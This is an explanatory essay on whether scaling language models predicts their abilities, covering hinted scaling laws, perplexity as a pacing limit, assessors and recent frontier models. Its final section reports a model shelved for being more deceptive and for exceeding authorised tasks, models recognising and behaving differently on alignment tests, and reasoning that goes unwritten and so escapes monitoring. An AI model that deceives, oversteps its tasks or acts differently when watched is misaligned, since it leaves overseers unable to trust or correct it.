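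A score of zero gives a developer no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the test easier. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. They can also add a stronger model's token scores to the weaker model's scores as it writes. Leaving aside adjustments for the lowest and highest possible scores, accuracy then follows

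accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c)

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the computation, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose ten times the computation adds 2 to the sum in brackets, and going from no help to full help adds 8. A quarter of the full help then raises the sum as much as ten times the computation does. If a model scores 0.7 percent without help and 73 percent with three-quarters of the full help, a model trained with 1,000 times the computation should score 73 percent without help. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to forecast the large model's score without help.

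The largest Delphi model scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A scaling law that used hints predicted this score to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. The hints came from a stronger model that could see the solutions. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

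This is a large improvement, but van Adrichem and colleagues made these forecasts for models that already existed, unlike Marin's forecast of the loss. Their main comparison also left out cases in which, without hints, either all the models scored zero or none did. The method usually needs worked solutions, so it would be hard to forecast with it whether a model will solve problems that people haven't solved.

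### The dispute over loss as a yardstick

If scores on ability tests are hard to forecast, developers could track the loss instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this on November 22, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1. A model with that perplexity is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

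Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. It also wasn't clear beforehand that advanced mathematics would appear at the loss it did. Developers may be able to tell from the loss that new abilities are coming, but so far they haven't been able to tell which ones to test for.

Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, its initial training on text, but objects to using loss alone as a limit because it doesn't reflect what models learn afterwards. IT之家 reports that o3's loss, 0.902, was almost the same as the figures given earlier for GPT-4o and o1, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and allowed o3.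 Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Anyone relying on the loss alone would have missed most of the progress in those years.

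The same figures also partly support Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are easier to compare because both answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide to ability only when the models' later training is similar.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by making the loss worse without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in real text. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

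Even honest developers can get different numbers, because the loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both need 200 nats to predict the same 1,000 bytes. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 225, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.89. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models a loss of 0.2 nats per byte. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, split into the same tokens, and got 0.819.

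Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

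Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but still think the limit would help. They add that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in place, so abilities could jump if someone later broke or relaxed it. Developers can forecast loss much more accurately than Kaplan's alternatives, which is an advantage for a limit meant to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

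### Which answers will be wrong

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's test score, a user wouldn't know which questions the model will get wrong. Users can partly judge this by how hard a question looks, but Zhou and colleagues found that models also fail on questions that people consider easy.

A second model, called an assessor, can learn from a record of which questions the first model got right and wrong. It then estimates the first model's chance of success on a new question before that model answers. A model can also learn to estimate its own chance of success. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but carried over only partly to new kinds, where they were less well calibrated.

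Random variation limits how well any assessor can do. GPT-5's results varied between attempts on about a third of the METR tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. If it succeeded half the time on those, someone who knew its exact success rate on every task would still wrongly predict about one in six attempts at tasks of this length.

An assessor's warnings also become less trustworthy as the model it watches improves. Suppose an assessor flags 70 percent of the questions that a model will get wrong and 10 percent of those it will get right. For 1,000 questions, the results would be:

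| | Model with 70% accuracy | Model with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 210 | 35 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 75% | 27% |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 90 | 15 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 12.5% | 1.7% |

The assessor is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both cases. The stronger model is far safer to use, but nearly three in four warnings about it are false, so a user may start to ignore them. Testing whether size makes errors harder to foresee requires a measure that doesn't depend on how many errors the model makes. One option is to repeatedly pick at random one question the model gets wrong and one it gets right, and count how often the assessor gives the first a lower chance of success.

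## What the largest models of 2025 and 2026 showed

The most expensive language models are a rougher test of scaling than the Delphi runs, because their developers disclose little and change many things at once. Critics cite several that disappointed, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

### A very large model and a small one that reasons

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest chat model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that the run cost slightly less than $500 million.

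OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote on the day GPT-4.5 was released that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). But The Decoder reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, thought the model performed as well as scaling predicted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with the earlier GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering.

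| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all five tests, so increasing size improved performance. It also scored far higher than o3-mini on factual questions, which a model can answer only if it has stored the facts. On competition mathematics, where a model can work out the answer, o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4.5 despite much less training.

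Epoch AI's figures imply that training GPT-4.5 took roughly 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations, if each processor ran at the 390 trillion operations per second that Meta reported for a large run of its own. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o mini, the likely starting point for o3-mini, took at most 10²⁵ operations.

GPT-4.5's size did little to make it decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. It answered 37.1 percent of the SimpleQA questions wrongly, down from 61.8 percent for GPT-4o, but it declined only about 0.4 percent. Its hallucination rate, as defined earlier, was 99 percent.

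### Behemoth and the setbacks of early 2026

In April 2025, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them used per token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that the model beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests while still in training. A month later, Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Analytics India Magazine relays a New York Times report that Meta finished training the model, held it back because of poor internal results, and later stopped testing it.

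The most detailed explanation comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, blame several decisions other than size:

- Many of Behemoth's layers divided text into fixed blocks, and the first token in each block received nothing from the text before it. This makes long reasoning harder, because an argument may run across several blocks.
- In training, each expert picked the tokens it would process from a large batch. A model writing an answer produces one token at a time, which leaves the experts little to choose from. Meta switched to a router that picks experts for each token partway through the run, and performance suffered.
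- Meta also changed its source of web text during the run, and had trouble cleaning the new text and removing duplicates.
- The team adopted some design choices without testing them separately on smaller models.

Meta hasn't confirmed this outside analysis, but it did report one difficulty that grew with size. It had to discard 95 percent of the example answers for Behemoth's later training to keep only the best, compared with 50 percent for smaller models. Behemoth was still useful for training the much smaller Llama 4 Maverick, which learned partly by imitating Behemoth's outputs.

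In March 2026, Reuters reported that Meta had postponed another model, Avocado, which performed better than Google's Gemini 2.5 but worse than Gemini 3. The same week, Elon Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus called Meta's and xAI's efforts two of the most expensive scientific experiments in history and said both had failed.

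These cases are weak evidence about the effect of size. A useful experiment would change only the size, but Behemoth's developers changed the routing and the data in the middle of the run. Musk's remark was about a company that had lost many of its staff, according to Fortune (2026), and Avocado's delay shows only that Meta was behind Google. Together, the cases support the conclusion that a huge budget doesn't guarantee a good model.

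### What the experts disagree about

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. One of his examples was Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times the computation of Grok 2. When Marcus used it, it generated a confidently worded account of an earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had never happened.

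Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes two prominent researchers with related views. Yann LeCun said in 2025, before leaving Meta, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Ilya Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

Sam Altman told an audience at Stanford that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided to me", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. The talk seems to date from 2026, since he mentioned a model that had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture. The Decoder adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had made similar remarks, but doesn't quote them.

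These positions conflict less than they appear to. LeCun and Sutskever doubt that scaling is enough, while Altman expects it to keep helping, and both views could be right. Marcus allows that scaling may be part of the solution, and Altman concedes that on very long tasks that need good judgement, language models "seem much worse than people". The disagreement is sharper over reliability, which Marcus listed among the core problems that larger models were not solving.

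### Science and reasoning in late 2026

Since then, models have produced scientific results that seemed far off in early 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

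The same month, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Each problem cost under $3 on average, and such problems typically take a world expert up to about a day. The graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, was even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

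Coveney and Succi argued in 2025 that making language models reliable enough for science was intractable. That now looks wrong for well-defined calculations in theoretical physics. The proof challenges their argument less, because they saw promise in having a model propose ideas and other software check them.

Even the physics result, one failure in 50, is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 11 percent. If a project needs ten such calculations in a row and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 82 percent at the measured error rate of 2 percent, but only 31 percent at 11 percent.

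### Why these results don't isolate size

Coveney and Succi's claim was about scaling, but the models behind these results differ from earlier ones in much more than size. Their developers also used more reinforcement learning, let them reason for longer, and gave some of them tools or automatic checkers. The setup in which a model is tested can matter a lot too. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3 to 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

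The computation figures suggest that larger training runs explain less of the improvement in models than many people assume. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心. Many took far fewer, and some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 above is roughly right, those models outperformed GPT-4.5 with less computation.

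OpenAI had already done something similar. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks. The reason was that later training cost much less to expand than pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the later training would cost only another $4 million and, after the advances of late 2024, be at least as useful.

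Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. It therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after GPT-5.

The pattern of progress across subjects also suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to recent gains. The best score on Epoch AI's general index of ability rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the acceleration began roughly when reasoning models arrived. Another Epoch AI analysis found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward the right ones. Marcus warned in 2025 that success in those subjects might not carry over to open-ended problems. Progress on WeirdML V2, a test that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on, didn't accelerate, though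 the comparison had only about a year of earlier data.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) comes closer to separating the causes. As Meta gave the model more reinforcement learning, its chances of solving a training problem in one attempt and at least once in 16 attempts both rose steadily. Accuracy also rose on tasks it had not trained on. Reinforcement learning doesn't add parameters, so the model became more reliable without getting bigger. Meta also compared training recipes using small models and concluded that its new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation.

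There is also evidence that pretraining helped. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results. Earlier models could already reason at length, so the improvement probably came partly from a better base model. But OpenAI doesn't report giving the old base model the same later training. It also credits the recent fall in loss to long-term research as well as computing power, so the lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model was larger.

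The loss figures may be flawed. They were measured on company code that is supposed to be absent from the training data. Patel and colleagues report that during the GPT-4.5 experiments, OpenAI discovered that parts of this code were copies of public code, so the model had memorised some of what it seemed to predict. thezvi notes that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on scaling, suspects a measurement artefact in the published curve. thezvi considers this possible but unlikely.

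Very large training runs have also been rare, partly because they need so many chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 and needed many of them to serve users. Developers had a cheaper way to improve their models, so the slow growth in the size of training runs isn't evidence that larger ones would have failed.

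No leading developer has published a comparison of error rates across base models of several sizes that were all given the same reinforcement learning, tools and time to reason.

### Newer models and alignment tests

A more capable model may also behave less dependably. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case shows that a newer model can behave worse, but not that size was the cause.

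By contrast, Anthropic's larger models had better automated misalignment scores. IT之家 gives the scores, on which lower is better, as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, from the smallest model to the largest. Kaplan warns that these are hard to interpret because models have become better at recognising tests. Meta had the same problem with Muse Spark. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had previously examined, and Meta found early signs that this changed the model's behaviour on a few alignment tests.

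Kaplan also acknowledges that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That makes a model's written reasoning a less complete record of why it acted as it did. Kaplan expects that developers can still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if they make the monitoring models more capable as the monitored models improve.
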